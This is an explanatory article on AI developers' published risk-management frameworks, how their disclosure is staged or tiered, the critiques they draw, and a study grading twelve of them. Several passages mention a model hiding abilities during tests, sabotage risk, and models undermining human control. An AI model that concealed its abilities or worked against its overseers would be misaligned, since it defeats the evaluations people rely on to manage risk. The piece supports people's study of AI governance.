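# Staged and Tiered Disclosure of AI Risk-Management Plans, and Public Feedback on Them

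## What are AI risk-management plans, and how can their disclosure be staged or tiered?

An AI risk-management plan sets out how a developer of highly capable AI models will identify, assess and reduce the severe risks those models could create. The general term is safety framework, but companies use different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and some laws now require them to.

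### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. All twelve describe measures against misuse of a released model, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the document. Eleven cover securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The firmer commitments are less common. Nine frameworks define capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to tests that draw out a model's full ability.

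Most of these documents address AI help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most capable ("frontier") models, which sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

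A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. For models with this ability, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as a set it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which automatically filter what users ask and what the model answers, and access controls that exempt trusted users from the filters. Anthropic also hires people to attack its defences, pays outsiders who find weaknesses in them, and maintains security controls.

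Pairing a threshold with a safeguard in this way creates an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to have the stated safeguards in place if a model reaches the stated capability. How binding the commitment is depends on the framework and its version. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious standard that it recommends for the whole industry. For the weapons threshold, meeting that standard requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing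 its weights. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

Other developers set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's threshold, as METR quotes it, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. xAI sets a numerical limit, requiring that before release its system answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This limit is easier to check than OpenAI's wording, but it measures how often the system refuses, and a model that refuses reliably may still have the dangerous ability.

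### System cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a general plan that a developer writes before it knows what its next models will be able to do. Two other kinds of document record what happened when the developer applied the plan. A system card accompanies a particular model and summarises its tests, their results and the safeguards. A risk report is a periodic document in which the developer makes its case for how large the risks from its current models are and why it is going ahead.

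The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 involved all three. Under Anthropic's framework at the time, a model would cross the threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On its policy's version-history page, Anthropic (2026) records that it concluded Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It had also noted in the system card that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published what it called an "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

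Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made risk reports a standing requirement. Anthropic publishes them with some redactions to protect details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with.

A company may now also have more than one framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Readers may therefore have to consult both a developer's voluntary plan and its legal one to find out what it has promised.

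### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic put the first company policy into effect on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year. This practice of a few companies became an international pledge on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen signatories, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

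The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to state the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Four more organisations joined later, bringing the total to twenty. As of December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; last revised March 2026) gives the same number. The twelve companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of them were among the original sixteen.

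METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, includes the remaining eight signatories. Six had published no such document: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Much of the change since then has been among companies already on the list. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's review of AI companies, reports fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as American and European legal deadlines approached.

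### The transparency clause

Commitment VII of the Seoul text also covers who should see what. Signatories are to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the preceding six commitments. They may hold back information if publishing it would "increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share detail that cannot be made public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The passage appears in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Belfield (2025) quotes it in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*.

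Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, stresses that this clause calls for proportionality, so a company can't withhold information just because it is commercially sensitive, but has to weigh that sensitivity against the benefit of openness. It is less clear from the grammar whether the same test applies to information that would "increase risk". If it does not, any added risk, however slight, would justify withholding. The text doesn't specify who should do the weighing, so in practice the company decides.

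The duty to share information with governments is also soft. Signatories "should" share the fuller detail "as appropriate", whereas the main commitments use "will". The clause names a company's home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. It therefore does not specifically direct an American developer to share anything with, for example, Britain or South Korea, the two governments that announced the commitments. They could qualify only as other "trusted actors", which the text does not define.

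In Belfield's example, a company could state publicly whether it considers the security of its data centre and training team good enough to meet its commitments. It would tell its home government which of RAND's five security levels it operates at, and what physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures it has taken. Publishing the full list of measures would help an attacker look for gaps.

### Staging and tiering

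People who argue about disclosure often treat two separate questions as one: how finished a plan must be when the developer publishes it, and who may read which parts.

In staged disclosure, a developer publishes an early draft and follows it with fuller or firmer versions. Under the Seoul text, signatories may change their approaches but should explain the changes, with reasons, in public updates. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In version 2.2, Anthropic named cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards but left the threshold to a future version. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform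 for sharing AI models.

Two tools help readers follow a plan through its stages. A change log publicly records what changed between versions and, ideally, why. A comment period gives anyone a fixed time to respond to a draft before the developer or public body adopts it.

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail at the same time, as in Belfield's security example. The public might get a redacted version and a regulator the full text. An external reviewer, an independent body that assesses a plan or report, may fall between the two and may see material the public does not. Redaction works best when the developer marks and explains each removal, since readers then at least know that something is missing.

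A plan can do well on one of these counts and badly on the other.

| | Anyone can read the plan | Only selected readers can |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is complete** | Complete and public: outsiders can check the developer's conduct against stated thresholds and safeguards. | Complete but secret: a regulator or reviewer can check it, and the public has to trust them. |
| **The plan is unfinished** | Public but vague: anyone can point out the gaps, but there is little to hold the developer to. | Unfinished and secret: a working draft, open to correction only by the few who see it. |

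The published frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia come close to the "public but vague" cell on one important point, because METR found no capability thresholds in them. A complete but secret plan is harder to identify, because outsiders can't confirm that the unpublished detail exists.

A real document may also be unfinished in some passages and withhold details in others. In October 2024 Anthropic published descriptions of the ASL-3 safeguards it was still building. It called them non-binding because the work was unfinished, and it kept the security section general to avoid weakening its defences. Anthropic disclosed that it planned to use decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders, but not how it would set them up. Readers could not tell from the text whether Anthropic had yet to decide those details or was withholding them. To fill the gap, the developer would have to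 do more work in the first case and show the details to an authorised reader in the second.

The dispute over these plans is mainly about staging. Some critics want a framework to be thorough before anyone relies on it, because the developer can decide later what a vague threshold meant. Others want developers to be free to publish early drafts and improve them in public, because outsiders can then correct mistakes. Tiering is a possible compromise, in which a regulator or external reviewer would hold a fuller plan while the public reads a shorter or earlier one. Each side would have to decide whether a thorough plan that only a few people can read meets its demands.

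## Why let developers publish unfinished plans?

The main case for early drafts comes from Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he argued that developers should treat a safety framework much as they treat software, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and fixing them.

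Karnofsky was defending a kind of document he had helped to design, and he had family and financial ties to AI developers. The 2024 article ends by disclosing that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He had disclosed the same ties in *We're Not Ready* (2023), a post about pausing AI development and the new company policies. The 2024 disclosure covers only family and money. In a later retrospective, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he helped METR develop and pitch the idea of these policies in 2023, and that he began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year after the company adopted it. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, a month after the article appeared.

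### The argument

Karnofsky begins with industries that assess risk well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses probabilistic risk assessment, which puts numbers on the chances of particular accidents. It can do this partly because it asks only what could damage a reactor core and release radioactivity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires studies that measure a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. In both cases the assessor knows which harms to look for and can collect data on them.

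AI developers have a much longer and vaguer list of possible harms, and far less data. In Karnofsky's example of chemical and biological weapons, a developer would want to know which steps of production a model can help with, for which weapons and for which people. It would also need a way to recognise a model that can give this help, and measures to stop people from coaxing help out of it or stealing its weights and retraining it. In 2024 there were no models of this kind to study, no incidents to count and no established safety programme to copy. Karnofsky thought well-grounded answers might not be available until dangerous systems already existed.

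Karnofsky then argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades, as it did in other industries. This weakens the common arguments for halting AI development until risk management can give high assurance, and for delaying regulation until the science settles. Either could mean a very long wait, and companies were not waiting to release their products. He concludes that the alternative to a rough commitment was probably no commitment at all.

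A rough commitment is also useful because a company that tries to follow it runs into problems it had not foreseen, and can use this experience to write a more rigorous version. Karnofsky compares such a commitment to a minimum viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version worth releasing. His earlier paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), adds that commitments have a political advantage, because people who disagree about whether severe risks are close can still agree on what a company should do if they arrive.

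### How the first frameworks described themselves

The three leading companies all presented their first frameworks as provisional. In September 2023 Anthropic called its commitments "an early iteration that we will build on". Three months later OpenAI put "Beta" in the title of its plan, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which said the estimates behind its risk levels were "speculative and will keep being refined as informed by future research". When Google DeepMind released its framework in May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described it in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* as "exploratory" and said they hoped to implement it fully by early 2025.

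Plans with these labels varied widely in how firmly they committed their developers. OpenAI's beta set definite rules based on tentative thresholds. The company would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and would stop developing one that scored above "high". Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for its fourth safety level, but it promised to write them before any model reached the third. Google DeepMind promised less, and a forum critique, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework Is Weak and Unambitious* (2024), pointed out that its plan often used the word "aim" and never "commit".

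In its announcement, Anthropic called the policy a best guess but also compared it to the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft, which aims to demonstrate safety rigorously. A reader could reasonably have taken the policy as either a provisional draft or an assurance of safety.

### Advice to critics and lawmakers

Karnofsky expected early frameworks to be under-explained and under-justified. He thought critics would get further by looking at how often a company revises its framework, and at whether it lists the important open questions and eventually resolves them. By this standard, companies were not doing very well in December 2024. He noted that few had published any revision and many developers had no framework at all.

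How often a developer revises its framework is a poor guide to how much it changes or whether it explains the changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of all twelve published frameworks. Anthropic had issued nine labelled versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver had issued two each, and the other five companies only one. xAI revised more often than every company but Anthropic, yet it published no account of what it had changed in any of its revisions. A new version can also change very little, as when Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 and Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments.

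Counting how often a company revises its plan does not show whether the plan is improving. Across the twelve pairs of versions that Zhu traced in detail, 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure is probably somewhat high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. On a strict count, the companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes. This falls to 30% if naming the affected type of commitment counts, even without explaining what happened to it. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the texts independently.

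Karnofsky's answer, from 2026, is that people should judge revisions on their merits and not assume that looser commitments are worse. That is fair, but it requires critics to examine the substance of each change, which is close to the scrutiny he asked them to put aside in 2024.

His other test, whether companies settle their open questions, works better because the companies list those questions themselves. For example, in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2025, Google DeepMind still calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. (Misalignment here means that a model might reason its way to undermining human control.) The company describes its misalignment thresholds as illustrative and does not say what level of risk it would accept. Anyone can check later versions to see whether that has changed.

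For lawmakers the problem is different, because governments can't iterate as companies do. Every amendment starts a new political fight, and an agency that has been given powers is hard to strip of them. Karnofsky offered three options that avoid writing immature ideas into law:

- Require or encourage companies to publish risk-management practices with certain broad features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to them.
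- Set up agencies or institutes that can hire experts and publish advice but have limited powers, which lawmakers could widen or narrow later.
- Define in general terms what lawsuits people can bring over actual or imminent harm, and let courts judge each case.

### Was the choice really rough plans or none?

Several critics deny that AI developers had so little to build on. Anthropic seemed to agree with them two months before Karnofsky's article, when it said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was drawing on practices from other high-consequence industries. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan identify features that the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries share and argue that AI can borrow them. The guest commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) draws lessons from cybersecurity,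 finance and environmental protection. Cybersecurity is arguably a closer match to AI than nuclear power is, since its practitioners also face new attacks and opponents who adapt.

An early critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), describes a few generic steps that most industries follow to manage risk, one of which is to define how much risk is acceptable. Doing this in advance makes a company's promises falsifiable and harder to loosen later. This step needs much less data than Karnofsky's argument suggests, because a developer can state what chance of a catastrophe it would tolerate long before it can measure that chance accurately.

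Another approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. *science AI xrisk article*, a personal web page, quotes an article in *Science* which proposes that AI developers should carry the burden of proof in this way, as companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already do. This approach does not depend on a mature science of AI risk, because a developer whose evidence is too weak to support the argument does not proceed. The disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of not knowing the risks. A safety-case rule delays the developer, while a rough framework leaves the public to bear much of the uncertainty through exposure to risks that nobody has measured.

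Karnofsky has since moved towards this view. In 2024 he used the FDA as an example of a system that AI regulation could not yet copy. In 2026 he wrote that, if governments suddenly wanted to make AI risks low, the best he could recommend was "an FDA-inspired regime", in which developers would have to argue that risks were low but would have some freedom in how they did so. His remaining objection is political. He sees little appetite for such rules, and he thinks a company that adopted them on its own would lose ground to less careful rivals.

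On data, though, events have largely supported him. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's weapons-related risk was low. More than nine months later, after a lot of work, including a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also records that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, so a demand for such thresholds in 2023 would probably still be unmet.

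But this also weakens the claim that publishing and revising produces the missing data. After more than two years of practice, Anthropic still could not say how dangerous its models were in the area where it had tried hardest to find out. It had, however, gained experience of running safeguards. Karnofsky says the policy got many teams with other priorities to cooperate on filters that resist misuse. Writing a public report on the ASL-3 safeguards showed the company where its defences were weakest. Afterwards, when somebody proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort, and he is an insider describing his own project. His account is still the most concrete evidence that an unfinished plan can change what a company does.

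The argument that developers could publish only a rough plan or no plan at all holds for precise risk estimates, which nobody could have supplied. It is much less convincing for stated risk tolerances and safety cases, which developers could have adopted in 2023 if they had been willing to accept the delays.

### When a failure cannot be undone

A software company can release a flawed product because it can usually repair the damage with an update. Some AI failures would cause damage that cannot be repaired. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The theft of a model's weights is a less extreme example, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

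Readers raised this problem as soon as OpenAI published its beta. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy that the plan was open to revision, but he thought its critical thresholds were too high and added that "if you get this wrong all could be lost". The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023) first called the release a good day for AI safety, but an update a day later warned that a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching the "critical" level in any category.

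The best reply to the objection is that both readers could point to the thresholds only because OpenAI had published them. A badly placed threshold does harm only when a company relies on it to decide that a model is safe to train or release, and early publication gives outsiders time to find the mistake before that happens. OpenAI intended this sequence, since it aimed to develop the science before anyone needed it.

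The reply depends on current models being well below the thresholds. In 2024 the developers believed they were, and Dragan and colleagues wrote that the risks in question were beyond the reach of existing models. By February 2026 Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for AI research. That month Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. At that point the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree.

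Revising the plan also takes time. Karnofsky began pushing for the third version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company released it a year later. At that pace, Anthropic could complete about two more major rewrites before the arrival of the capabilities its leaders expected. Smaller revisions have come faster, and Anthropic listed four between April and July 2026, but fixing a flaw in the basic design may require a major rewrite.

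Defenders of iteration also appeal to history. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that today's strict aviation rules grew over decades from company practice and voluntary standards, which governments gradually turned into law. Karnofsky similarly suggested in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that AI companies could prototype policies for regulators to adopt later. The aviation history is accurate, but the industry learned a good deal from crashes. Although those crashes were disasters for the people involved, the industry and society survived to apply the lessons, which might not be true after the worst AI outcomes.

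Karnofsky argues that withholding a plan would not stop companies from building the models. If they will build them anyway, a rough plan still reduces the risk a little, and he does not think the choice is between near-perfect safety and certain disaster. This is a good reason to publish early, but a much weaker reason to rely on what has been published. A company can limit the danger by adding protection when it is unsure whether it is needed, as Anthropic did when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary. Anthropic could be this cautious because those safeguards were feasible. The safeguards for the next level were not, and Anthropic changed the policy.

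### Would demanding rigour put companies off?

In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that calls for an absolute standard of rigour "may be less productive" than calls for steady, visible progress. He did not name a company that had kept a plan private for fear of criticism, and the evidence that companies do this is indirect.

Most of the evidence points against Karnofsky's worry that criticism will scare companies off publishing. Critics attacked the first frameworks in 2023 for falling short of ordinary risk management, and companies kept publishing until there were twelve. Low expectations did not bring in everyone either. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and six signatories still published nothing. The Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that outside demands can draw out more detail, although a company can't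 avoid a law by staying silent, as it can avoid criticism. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) predicts that public grades could push companies to improve in the hope of being seen as leaders. Karnofsky could still be right, since a company that criticism had scared off would have little reason to say so.

Better evidence suggests that strict consequences may make a company less candid about its results, even if they don't stop it from publishing a plan. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. The incentive is plausible, though Anthropic's argument calls for some caution because the company used it to justify loosening its own promises. Another remedy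 would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Besides, a plan can make drastic promises without being thorough, or be thorough and still leave room for judgement. Anthropic's first policy had relatively little justification behind it and was widely read as a promise to pause. Karnofsky later concluded that a company should avoid commitments it can't be confident are good. That advice conflicts somewhat with treating a policy as a minimum viable product. Users of an early product can put up with a bad feature or stop using it, but people may make plans around an early promise.

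In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to drop its promise to pause, and that some had made career decisions based on that promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its word. The 2023 announcement described the policy as a whole as an "early iteration" but did not specify which promises might be dropped. A developer could avoid some of this dispute by marking each commitment as firm or provisional when it first publishes the plan.

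## Why demand a thorough plan before anyone relies on it?

Critics who want thorough plans object when a company uses an unfinished plan to justify building or releasing a more dangerous model, or when a government accepts one as evidence that the company has the risks under control. They seldom object to early publication itself. They think companies and governments should rely on a plan only if outsiders can work out how much risk the company accepts and can later check whether it kept its promises.

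### The comparison with older industries

A 2023 critique called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong". It compared METR's outline of such a policy, and the version Anthropic had just adopted, with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. Under that standard, an organisation sets a limit on risk, then finds, estimates and reduces the risks it faces.

The critic argued that the AI policies left out the decision about how much risk to take. Their thresholds were defined by abilities, such as helping most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon, with no explanation of why the line belonged there. Nobody can judge whether a model that could help only a tenth of those people would be acceptable unless they know what chance of a catastrophe the company is prepared to run.

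The policies also lacked a systematic way to find dangers that nobody had thought of. The critic cited Chernobyl, where the engineers had not believed such an accident was possible. METR's outline also included an exception for a developer that considers itself safer than its rivals and wants to stay ahead of them. The critic pointed out that every developer thinks of itself this way and so could claim the exception. Anthropic's first policy contained only a weakened form of this exception. The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's current policy, which leaves its strictest standard as a recommendation for the whole industry.

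The critic conceded that risk experts in fields such as medical devices consider the ISO standards very weak, and that general-purpose AI would need much more detailed ones. Following the standard would have given the policies a clearer structure, but not the missing estimates. To get those, the critic proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists, who would use a published method. Their estimates would still be judgements, but the company would not have picked the people making them.

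### Known dangers and total danger

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is a later critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for warning that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The paper gives their own views, not those of the institute as a whole. It reviews early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concludes that the companies listed the dangers they could foresee without estimating the total danger.

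Collman and colleagues compare managing AI risk to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, tries to get a better detector, and allows for the mines it will still miss. Most of the frameworks covered detectable risks to some extent, and a few companies were working on better detection, but Collman and colleagues found almost nothing that allowed for the risks detection would still miss.

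Their clearest example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. In the same policy, it recognised that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but left it out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is no reason to leave a danger out. Anthropic could have justified the omission with a supported claim that the chance of a persuasion-related catastrophe was below some stated percentage.

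They see similar overconfidence in the testing. A test shows what a model did for its testers. Users may later get more out of the same model with better tools or further training, and a model might hide an ability during the test. A result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but several frameworks treated it as the model's actual ability. OpenAI's beta called for evaluations often enough "to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever the effective computing power used in training more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a smaller increase could produce a dangerous ability.

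They want each company to publish its estimates of:

- the total risk it is creating, and how much would remain after safeguards
- how often its tests raise false alarms or miss a real danger
- how reliable its safeguards are
- how much remaining risk it is willing to accept.

The company would explain how it reached each figure. According to the paper, NASA often publishes its estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

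One objection is that any such number for AI would be a guess that readers might mistake for a measurement. Collman and colleagues accept that it may be a guess, but they think publishing it would give critics something definite to dispute, and that a wide range would honestly show how little is known. They would also accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators who could recognise an inadequate plan and had the power to stop the work.

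This is a good answer for known dangers, since a company that keeps developing a model has already decided, at least implicitly, that those risks are tolerable. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has imagined, because estimates of those depend heavily on the estimator's general outlook. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with today's understanding, but an optimistic developer could publish a very low estimate and still formally comply with their demand. Outsiders could criticize the estimate but would have little evidence to correct it.

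### A common scale

The 2024 paper *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* offers a way for outsiders to compare plans. It has seven criteria, which address three broader questions:

- Would the plan keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? Graders assess its credibility, meaning the evidence behind it, and its robustness to mistakes and surprises.
- Will the company follow it? The criteria here are feasibility, compliance, and whether the staff responsible have enough resources and independence.
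- Can outsiders tell? Graders look at transparency and at external scrutiny.

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. For robustness, for example, a grader would ask whether the company has safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revisions. For transparency, the grader would ask whether the description is complete enough for someone else to carry out the plan. The grader gives each criterion one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), based on how fully the plan satisfies it, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes.

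Independent experts could assign the grades in a survey. They could instead discuss their first grades in a workshop and then revise them, which is known as a Delphi study. A third option is an audit, in which reviewers see confidential material and interview staff. An audit suits the questions about adherence best, because reviewers cannot tell from a published text whether a safety team has enough time or whether a product team can overrule it.

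The feasibility criterion also discourages graders from simply demanding more promises. A company can write a strict, detailed plan that it has no means of carrying out, and a grader should mark it down for that. Anthropic's earlier commitments on securing future models might have scored well on ambition and poorly on feasibility.

Alaga and colleagues illustrated the scale with hypothetical frameworks and did not grade real ones. They warn that few people have the expertise to judge, and that graders may disagree because terms such as "robustness" are hard to measure. They also advise against a single overall grade, because a plan that earned an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it earned an A for everything else.

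They agree with Karnofsky that first versions will probably be inadequate. But they think governments, rather than companies, should decide when a later version is good enough, with advice from academics and civil society.

### Scoring the twelve published frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They did the study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

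The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes and checks the decisions. Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the topic, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means an exemplary one. The researchers combined the scores using weights based on their own view of what matters most.

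For example, G42 scored 54% for decision-making, the average of four equally weighted criteria: 0% for naming an owner for each risk, 90% for its management risk committee, 75% for its rules on whether to proceed with a model, and 50% for its procedures after an incident. Decision-making makes up a quarter of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total.

| | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
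|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
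| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The detailed scores support much of the earlier criticism. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

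The overall percentages are harder to interpret. Three of the study's six authors helped write the benchmark, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. They did not score a nuclear operator or an airline on the same criteria, so a median of 18% does not show how far AI companies lag behind those industries.

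The weighting also gives only about 3% of the total to a policy of halting work when safeguards fall short, which many readers would consider central to a framework. Anthropic scored 50% on it, and a zero would have lowered its overall score by less than two points. A single average also lets good governance make up for weak risk analysis, the problem Alaga and colleagues had warned about. G42 came third largely because of its governance score. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

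Stelling and colleagues admit three main limits:

- They scored only the published frameworks. A company with good private practices and a thin document would score too low, and one that ignored its own promises would score too high. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results.
- They checked whether a framework describes a process, and could not establish whether the process is any good. A company can earn credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.
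- Scoring involves judgement. Two researchers did the first round and two more reviewed the results for consistency, but other graders could reasonably disagree.

The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

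Some of the scores describe plans that companies have since replaced. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its plan, from May 2025, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The study used xAI's framework of August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. The five leading developers had fuller frameworks by summer 2026, so their scores may not reflect what they now promise.

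### What the 54% shows

A hypothetical company that copied the best published provision on every criterion would score 54%, which is the study's most encouraging figure. It might take its security measures from Amazon, its management risk committee from G42 and its testing schedule from Anthropic. Its score would be three times the median and 20 points above the highest-scoring real company.

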